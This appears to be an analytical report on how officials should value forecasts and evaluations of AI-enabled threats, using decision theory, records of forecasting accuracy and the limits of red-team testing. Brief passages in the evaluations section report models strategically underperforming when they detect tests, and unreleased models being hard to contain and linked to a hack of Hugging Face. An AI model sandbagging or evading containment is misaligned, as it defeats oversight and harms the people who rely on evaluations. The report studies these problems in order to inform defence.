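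An official who foresees that attackers will switch can avoid this harm by hardening, so the information is then worth zero rather than less than zero. The official may also be able to hide the defense. Switching isn't always easy. A fraud ring can change its script in an afternoon but can't readily start making pathogens. If attackers do switch to something less damaging, the defense has still reduced the damage.

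Foresight helps less when attackers learn from it too. A published study of which water controllers are easiest to disrupt is useful to anyone who wants to disrupt them. The 70 percent forecasts reduce the expected loss from 50 to 42.2, but if publishing them made every attack more than about 18 percent more damaging, the state would have been better off without them. The usual answer is to give sensitive details only to the defenders who can act on them, but small utilities that never receive the details can't use them. A planner deciding whether to publish should compare what attackers would newly learn with what defenders would fix. Publishing the August advisory on Siemens controllers was a fairly easy decision because attackers were already exploiting the weaknesses it described.

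### When information removes insurance

Public information can also cause harm by preventing people from sharing risks. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after an early example in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971). Suppose three counties know that a cyberattack will hit exactly one of them, with equal probability, and cost it 90. If they agree to split the bill, each pays 30. If a forecaster announces the victim before they sign, the other two counties have no reason to join, and the victim pays the full 90. Each county's expected loss was 30 either way, but the announcement harms a county that couldn't survive a loss of 90.

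This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers a single decision-maker whose options stay the same. Here the announcement removes an option that all three counties wanted. They can avoid the problem by signing the agreement before anyone commissions the forecast. The announcement may also do enough good to make up for the lost insurance. If the named county could use the warning to reduce its loss from 90 to 20, the average loss per county would fall from 30 to about 7. The problem is therefore most serious when information arrives too late to prevent the damage but early enough for insurers to withdraw.

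### Planners who misuse good information

The theorem also assumes that the planner combines evidence correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat an AI recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both draw partly on the same sources, and who therefore count the shared evidence twice. With little overlap, the advice still helps them. With moderate overlap, a weak AI system makes their decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, either the person or the AI alone always decides better than the two together.

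Double counting can happen with human forecasters too. Suppose a second team repeats the first team's 70 percent forecasts, and the official believes the two teams worked separately. When both teams name C, the official puts the probability of C at 0.84 and builds the defense against it, although the true figure is still 0.54. This mistake adds 1.8 to the expected loss, even if the second report is free. Before treating agreement between reports as confirmation, a planner should find out whether they share sources.

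Early advice can also discourage people from finding out more. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a decision-maker who gets free AI advice and can then pay for further inquiry. They measure the quality of the final decision, leaving out the cost of the inquiry. The advice never lowers that quality on average when there are only two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three. In one example, a clinician is considering a treatment that helps severely ill patients a great deal and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. The advice can make the clinician confident enough to stop testing, even though further tests would have led to better treatment decisions. An official facing three threats could make the same mistake by canceling a detailed study after a cheap forecast seems to answer the question.

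### When new evidence widens uncertainty

So far the official has had a single probability for each threat. Some theorists think that people with little evidence should use a range of probabilities instead, in which case learning can increase their uncertainty. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied this effect, called dilation, systematically in 1993. In Bradley and Steele's example, two urns again hold ten marbles each, but this time nobody knows how the ten black and ten white marbles are divided between them. Before anyone learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of drawing black is exactly one half. Afterward it could be anything from zero to one, whichever urn it was.

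The same bet on black, which wins 3 or loses 1, has an expected gain of 1 before the bettor learns which urn it is. Afterward, the expected gain could be anywhere between −1 and 3. A cautious bettor who always chooses the option with the best worst case would then refuse the bet and gain nothing. Foreseeing this, the bettor would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay not to learn. A defense official who knows only that two hacking groups together use a certain method half the time could be in a similar position after learning which group is active.

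Bradley and Steele attribute much of the problem to the cautious rule. They prefer a rule that rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. Under that rule, accepting free evidence is always permissible, though refusing it sometimes is too. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, point out that dilation requires some possible connection between the evidence and the question, so learning one can't widen the range for the other if the planner knows that the two are independent in the full statistical sense. Unlike Bradley and Steele's bettor, an agency can also commit to a plan before the intelligence arrives and specify which findings would justify changing it. Dilation is therefore only a weak reason to refuse intelligence, though planners should still consider it when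 choosing decision rules.

### Are the probabilities too arbitrary to use?

A more basic objection to every calculation so far is that the probabilities are guesses, because there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics from which to estimate them. An official who enters 0.2 for the pathogen might as easily have entered 0.02, and the arithmetic makes the guess look like a measurement. An agency could also choose its probabilities to justify a program it already wanted.

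Planners can answer part of this objection by calculating the probability at which a decision changes and judging only whether the actual probability is above or below it. In the three-threat example, an official who is sure that no threat has a probability above 0.6 should harden, and doesn't need to know whether A's probability is 0.3 or 0.5. In a more realistic case, suppose a $10 million laboratory would reduce the damage from a pathogen attack from $10 billion to $8 billion. It breaks even if the chance of an attack during its lifetime is 0.5 percent. One expert might put that chance at 2 percent and another at 20 percent, but both should support the laboratory. An official who rejects the laboratory as too expensive is acting as if the chance were below 0.5 percent, even without naming a probability.

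If the plausible range for the probability runs from 0.01 to 5 percent, the threshold doesn't settle the decision. But that is also when better information could be worth buying, because it might change the decision.

The break-even probability is only as reliable as the estimate of the damage. If an attack might cost anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and the laboratory would always prevent a fifth of the loss, the break-even probability could be as high as 5 percent or as low as 0.005 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for the rarest and most destructive threats, where both the probability and the damage are guesses. For these threats, an official should calculate the break-even probability for several sizes of attack and distrust any study that reports a single value for the information.

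## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities and AI-enabled harm been?

Before hiring a forecasting team, the official in the three-threat example needed to know whether its forecasts are right more than 60 percent of the time. Forecasts of AI capabilities now have a usable track record, and forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, the standard tests of what these systems can do. Very few forecasts of AI-enabled attacks have reached the dates they were made for, so there is little evidence of their accuracy.

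### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organizers designed the tournament's four stages to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that improved other participants' predictions.

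By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about language models' test scores, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

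| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single misjudgment about language models could have produced all four of these failures, so they are not independent. The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they did. A planner therefore can't correct these predictions by assuming that every technology will arrive earlier than forecast.

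Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. Planners can extend a trend themselves for free, so the value of a paid forecast depends on how much it improves on the trend.

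However, forecasts that extend a trend become inaccurate when the trend changes. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

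### One-year surveys and a standing panel

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. The website AI Digest collected answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

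Several things could explain the improvement. The respondents forecast only one year ahead, and OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. They were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people who expected fast progress and a high risk of catastrophe. Such a group might overestimate progress in a slow year.

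The forecasts for 2026 can't be scored until the year ends, but some forecasters already consider theirs too conservative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted how well AI would write software by the end of the year, and a month later wrote that those forecasts already felt "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that one new model exceeded the writer's expectations and that its successor did too.

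The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. Its second wave, in August and September 2025, drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, as Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. The Millennium Prize problems are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so this alone doesn't discredit the panel, but the error is again an underestimate of AI progress, as in 2022.

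Most of LEAP's questions have later deadlines. Until those pass, its repeated surveys can show how much experts change their minds but not whether they are right. Older surveys have the same limitation. AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a 2018 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers had learned from recent progress or were continuing an old habit of predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away.

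### Why computing power is a poor guide

Many forecasters start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. It seems easier to predict than capability because it depends on chips, electricity and money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses it to predict METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Training compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, greater spending on compute also produces better algorithms, so time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and a slowdown in compute would slow them too.

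Forecasts based on compute need accurate figures, which outsiders have often lacked. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) adds that public estimates have typically been too high and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it remains relevant to forecasts.

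If analysts believe that a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ operations when it took a third of that, they will expect less wealthy groups to reach it later than they could, which makes planners complacent. Regulators who rely on compute thresholds have a similar problem. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models, and that the company now recommends 10²⁵.

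Forecasters also disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. An earlier estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, was threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure for recent models at 16- to 60-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that this result depends mainly on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The faster the rate a planner assumes, the sooner they will expect a group with a hundredth of a leading company's compute to match that company's current capabilities.

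| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a hundredth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

An emergency agency could build a new laboratory in four years but probably not in one.

Pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text before its later training, has both understated and overstated gains in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because the company had improved the later training. METR estimates that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured capability has not sped up to match.

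### Forecasts of harm

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their 2050 forecasts gives a chance of roughly 16 to 18 percent by 2031.

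Officials planning against attacks shouldn't use those numbers directly, because the 62 percent includes many accidents, against which threat intelligence would be of little help. The panelists most often expected the event to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They considered transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less likely.

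In the same wave, the panel made forecasts that are easier to check. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel predicted future losses if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and if it progresses rapidly.

| Year | Experts' median, slow progress | Experts' median, rapid progress | 2022–2025 growth rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
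| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

If losses keep growing at their recent rate, by 2031 they will exceed the experts' median forecast for rapid progress. That growth may not continue, but planners should take the higher figure seriously because the 2022 participants did not forecast more accurately than trend lines. The FBI's total for 2026 will be an early but imperfect test, since the two scenarios describe AI in 2030 and nobody can be sure until then which scenario's forecasts to score.

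Only one closely relevant forecast of an attack has been settled. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack by a state would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before July 1, 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Their final combined probability was 4 percent, and the answer was no (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025).

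The 4 percent forecast was correct, but it is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who had said 20 percent would also have thought "no" the likely outcome. It was also the crowd's estimate just before the question closed, when almost no time remained for an attack, and a planner would have needed a good estimate in December.

The question's definition also excluded some serious attacks. A two-hour outage would have counted as significant, but the attacker had to have ties to a state, and the attack had to make substantial use of AI. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the UK and EU blamed Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid that same December, which could have cut power to 500,000 people had it worked. A successful attack there would still not have changed the answer, because Poland was not among the 19 countries the question covered.

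### The UK's cyber assessments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published a series of assessments of AI and cyberattacks. They use the probability scale that UK intelligence analysts share, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent and "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent.

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected AI to give the most help to unskilled attackers writing deceptive messages, and considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely by 2027, but warned that technical surprise was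 likely.

That November, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. People still directed the campaign, so the May judgment still holds. But the group had automated most of the work within six months of the assessment, which covered a period of more than a year and a half.

The agency was more confident in its November 2026 review. It considered it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. In December, it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency's tone has become more urgent, but it judged different events each time, so its assessments can't be used to measure how much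 its probabilities have risen.

The agency has forecast attackers' methods well. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 relied on known software flaws, stolen passwords and deception, as it had predicted in its 2024 assessment. It may have underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but fast progress in capability doesn't immediately lead to harm. Software companies are using AI to find and fix far more flaws, yet experts had not observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit them, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

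### Which judgments can anyone score?

A forecast can be scored only if people can tell whether the event happened by the deadline. The phrase "by 2028" could mean before the start of that year or before its end. If "highly likely" means an 85 percent chance by the deadline, and the risk of a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is the same every month, the chance of at least one attack in any six months is about 56 percent with the earlier deadline and 35 percent with the later one. An official deciding whether to buy backup systems this year or next would want to know which deadline the agency meant.

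| Judgment | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| A state's AI-enabled attack disrupts infrastructure before July 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | Yes. It had a deadline, a list of countries and a definition of disruption |
| An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes, but perhaps not for decades, and people may dispute whether AI caused it |
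| Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 (NCSC) | Partly. "Advanced" has no definition, and victims may not know how much people were involved |
| AI-powered malware appears in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin) | Mostly, if investigators identify the malware and publish what they find |
| States "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by 2028 (Constantin) | No. "Routinely" has no threshold, and states conceal their operations |
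| AI increases the "speed, scale and efficiency" of hostile actors (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)) | No. There is no baseline, amount or date |

A planner can't estimate an agency's error rate from judgments so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong. Such judgments can still be useful. A utility manager who learns that attackers will exploit old flaws faster has a reason to patch sooner, even without an exact probability.

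### What accuracy should a planner assume?

Nobody has measured how often forecasters correctly name the next AI-enabled threat, which is the figure the three-threat example requires. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions about the coming year in AI, offers a loose comparison. Of 59 predictions from its 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 (53 percent) came true. Many were bold guesses about unlikely events, so this rate doesn't translate directly into accuracy at choosing among three threats.

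For a team with no record on attacks, a reasonable starting assumption, based on judgment rather than measurement, is that its forecasts are right 50 percent of the time, with a range from 40 to 60 percent. In the example, the EVSI is then 1.25, with a range from 0 to 4, so the forecasts are at best as good a purchase as the extra hardening. A team that claims to be right 70 percent of the time should have to prove it. Ten past forecasts aren't enough, because a team that is right only half the time has a 17 percent chance of getting at least seven of them right. Its chance of getting at least 21 out of 30 right is only 2 percent, but few teams have made 30 forecasts of serious attacks whose deadlines have passed.

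Capability forecasts need two error rates, one for missing advances that happen and one for predicting advances that don't. The record suggests that misses have been more common on benchmarks. In a hypothetical example, a planner thinks there is an even chance that AI will gain some dangerous skill within a year. The forecasters predict 40 percent of the advances that occur and give a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where none does. If they predict that AI will gain the skill, the planner's estimate should rise from 50 to 80 percent, but if they predict that it won't, the estimate should fall only to 40 percent. With any forecasters who tend to underestimate progress, a prediction that an advance will happen should change the plan more than a prediction that it won't.

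People who forecast AI capabilities well may not forecast threats well. Respondents to the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but wrong about revenue and public attention, which depend on what people do with AI. Attacks also depend on people's choices, and attackers try to hide what they are doing. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, so planners can't use the accuracy of people's benchmark forecasts to decide whose warnings of catastrophe to believe.

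Even a perfect capability forecast would leave most of the uncertainty about some threats unresolved. Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of gaining the skill needed to shut down a water system this year. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that someone with access will try, and any attempt has a 50 percent chance of getting past the defenses. The probability of a successful attack is then 5 percent. Learning that AI will certainly gain the skill doubles that to 10 percent. But if the chance of an attempt could be anywhere from 2 to 80 percent, the probability of a successful attack still ranges from 1 to 40 percent.

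## What can evaluations of AI systems tell defenders, and what can they not?

Forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do, while evaluators test systems that already exist. An evaluation can provide strong evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, but often only weak evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have gotten the model to perform at its best. Evaluations also don't show whether anyone will use a dangerous capability.

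### Evaluations as diagnostic tests

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears.

In the three-threat example, threat C has a probability of 0.2. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that C will arrive if a new AI model can carry out a certain attack and won't arrive otherwise. Suppose also that an evaluation for this capability has a sensitivity of 30 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. In 1,000 years like the coming one, the model would have the capability in 200, and the evaluators would find it in 60 of those. They would also report it by mistake in 16 of the other 800. Since 60 of the 76 positive results would be right, a positive result should raise the official's probability of C from 20 to 79 percent. Since 140 of the 924 negative results would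 be wrong, a negative result should lower it only to 15 percent.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result as evidence. It is the probability of getting that result if the capability exists, divided by the probability of getting it if the capability doesn't. Here it is 15 (0.30 ÷ 0.02) for a positive result and about 0.71 (0.70 ÷ 0.98) for a negative one. The planner multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 4 become 15 to 4 after a positive result and about 0.71 to 4 after a negative one. A result with a ratio of 1 would not be evidence either way.

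The official should build the defense against C after a positive result, because the 79 percent chance of C is above the 62.5 percent threshold, and otherwise harden broadly as planned. The evaluation has an EVSI of 1, all of it from positive results. If better testing raised the sensitivity to 80 percent, the EVSI would rise to 4. But if the sensitivity stayed at 30 percent and the false alarm rate rose from 2 to 5 percent, the chance of C after a positive result would be only 60 percent. That is below the threshold, so the official would harden broadly whatever the result, and the EVSI would be zero.

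### How much a clean result can prove

In red-team evaluations, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much anyone can learn when the testers fail. It compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. The table applies Kaur's formulas to a planner who initially considers the two equally likely and then sees the results of 520 test prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark.

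| Higher of the two harm rates | Probability of the higher rate after no harmful answers | Probability of the higher rate after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |

A test that finds no harmful answers is strong evidence about common harms. In a test of about 500 prompts, a model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 would probably give about five. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a clean result from the same test changes a planner's estimate of the risk by almost nothing. Changing the odds tenfold would take about 460,000 prompts. Kaur checked eight sets of evaluations and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

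More skillful testing can provide evidence of safety that more prompts can't. Suppose a team of testers would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of safe ones. One failure by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would be for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A team that succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety when it fails, so a team's success rate alone is a poor measure of its usefulness.

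Defenders often care more about whether a model can give harmful answers at all than about how often it does, since an attacker can keep trying. One harmful answer that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that it can, but finding none on a benchmark does almost nothing to rule it out.

### Where the errors come from

Weak elicitation makes an evaluation more likely to miss a capability that a model has. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for example by giving it tools or more attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), citing the testing organization Apollo Research, reports that models that fail a task on the first try without tools often succeed with better elicitation. A score therefore describes a model in one setup, and a patient attacker may have a better one. Kaur notes that models can also detect some evaluations and strategically underperform on them.

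Negative results also go out of date quickly, so defenders can't rely on them for long. Early in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits (working attack code) for security flaws the model had found in Firefox. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*).

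When a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score about the same on it and are hard to tell apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. On such a benchmark, a much more capable new model may score only a point or two above the last one because there is little room left to show a larger difference, and defenders would get no warning of the jump in ability.

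Many tests also leave out the hard part of a real attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and used only two. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions, which are unrealistic, or for relying on a language model to grade the answers. Neither benchmark they used covers social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up passwords or money. Defenders who relied on these two benchmarks might raise a false alarm over a model that passes both but fails in a real company's network, or miss one that fails both but writes excellent phishing emails. Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators may have to prompt a model to do some of the work of developing a weapon.

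### What it means to be unable to rule out a danger

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites 2025 warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. It concludes that current tests generally can't rule out any given harmful capability.

The three-threat example shows how a developer can reach this position even when a test finds nothing. Suppose the developer will dismiss a danger only if its probability is below 5 percent. One negative result leaves the probability of C at 15 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take five negative results in a row, from tests with unrelated weaknesses. If the same poor elicitation affected all five tests, the later results would add little to the first.

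Defenders shouldn't treat such a statement as a positive result, though. A developer might make it about a model that nearly passed every test, or about one that failed every test because the tests were too weak to settle the question. Before moving money, a planner should find out which tasks the model completed, with what tools and help, and which it failed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends feeding evaluation results into a broader risk model, because no single benchmark can determine whether an AI system has crossed an intolerable threshold.

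### Models that outsiders can't test

Defenders also have to allow for models they have never seen. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In internal tests, the sources said, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, but it would leave outside evaluators with less to test.

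Most attackers can't use the internal models either, so evaluations of public models are still a reasonable guide to what criminals can do this month. But a spy might steal an internal model, or the model itself might cause harm. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

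Public evaluations are a worse guide to next year's attacks because developers may disclose a new capability months after they first see it. The adaptation buffer is the period between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability, and defenders can use only the part that remains after they learn of the demonstration. If a company sees a new hacking skill in an internal model in January and discloses it in July, and other developers release models with the same skill the following January, defenders get six months to prepare instead of twelve.

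### From a test score to expected harm

Planners need to estimate expected loss, but even an accurate evaluation measures only a capability. Murray and colleagues, from the research organization SaferAI and several other institutions, built nine models to connect the two. Each covers one kind of attacker, target and method, from amateurs sending phishing emails to leading states stealing secrets. To estimate yearly harm, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

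If 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of those attempts succeeded, and each success cost $1 million, the expected harm would be $50 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 20 percent, the harm would more than double, to about $104 million.

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do. Its 14 categories include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so the model multiplies the stages' probabilities. An attacker with an 80 percent chance at each of five stages succeeds 33 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 90 percent, the success rate rises to 59 percent.

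The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if AI could complete particular benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. For example, an expert might judge how many more criminal groups would attempt ransomware attacks if AI could solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team several hours.

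These judgments are the weakest part of the analysis. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Those nine gave estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, because each model required about 50 estimates per expert. One expert gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty, and another estimated that attackers with AI would do worse than the baseline by a factor of three. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

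For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If the human experts were closer to the truth, the other eight models' estimates of the danger are probably too low.

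In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 appeared to increase expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and to reduce it for espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the method. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided range of estimates with a narrow one, which lowered the average. Planners therefore shouldn't conclude that AI had made large companies safer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, though they consider the results useful for setting priorities.

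### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

The researchers also measured how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty about total harm. For each factor, they compared the full range of possible harm with the range that would remain if they knew that factor exactly. All four contributed similar amounts.

This limits what better evaluations can do for a planner. Each estimate assumed the benchmark results were known, so all of this uncertainty would remain even if the score were measured perfectly. A more realistic test could narrow the range for the probability of success, but it would do little to help estimate how many groups will attack or how often. The human experts disagreed most about such quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Public data can't resolve these disagreements, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims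 often conceal their losses.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities and that defenders don't respond. They can't cover entirely new kinds of attack, because these have no baseline.

### Worms and blackouts

Evaluations reveal more about some threats than others, as two 2026 reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) illustrate. Halstead and Righetti's report focuses on worms (malicious programs that spread from computer to computer on their own) that destroy or encrypt data. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, in 2017. Both used powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Attackers put the exploits into worms within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this speed as evidence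 that writing such "elite exploits" is much harder than the rest of the work.

An evaluation is more useful when one stage of an attack is much harder than the others, because evaluators can learn a great deal by testing that stage alone. Suppose an attack has four stages with a 90 percent chance of success each and a fifth with a 1 percent chance. The overall chance of success is less than 1 percent. AI that made the four easy stages certain would raise it only to 1 percent, while AI that raised the hard stage to 25 percent would raise it to about 16 percent.

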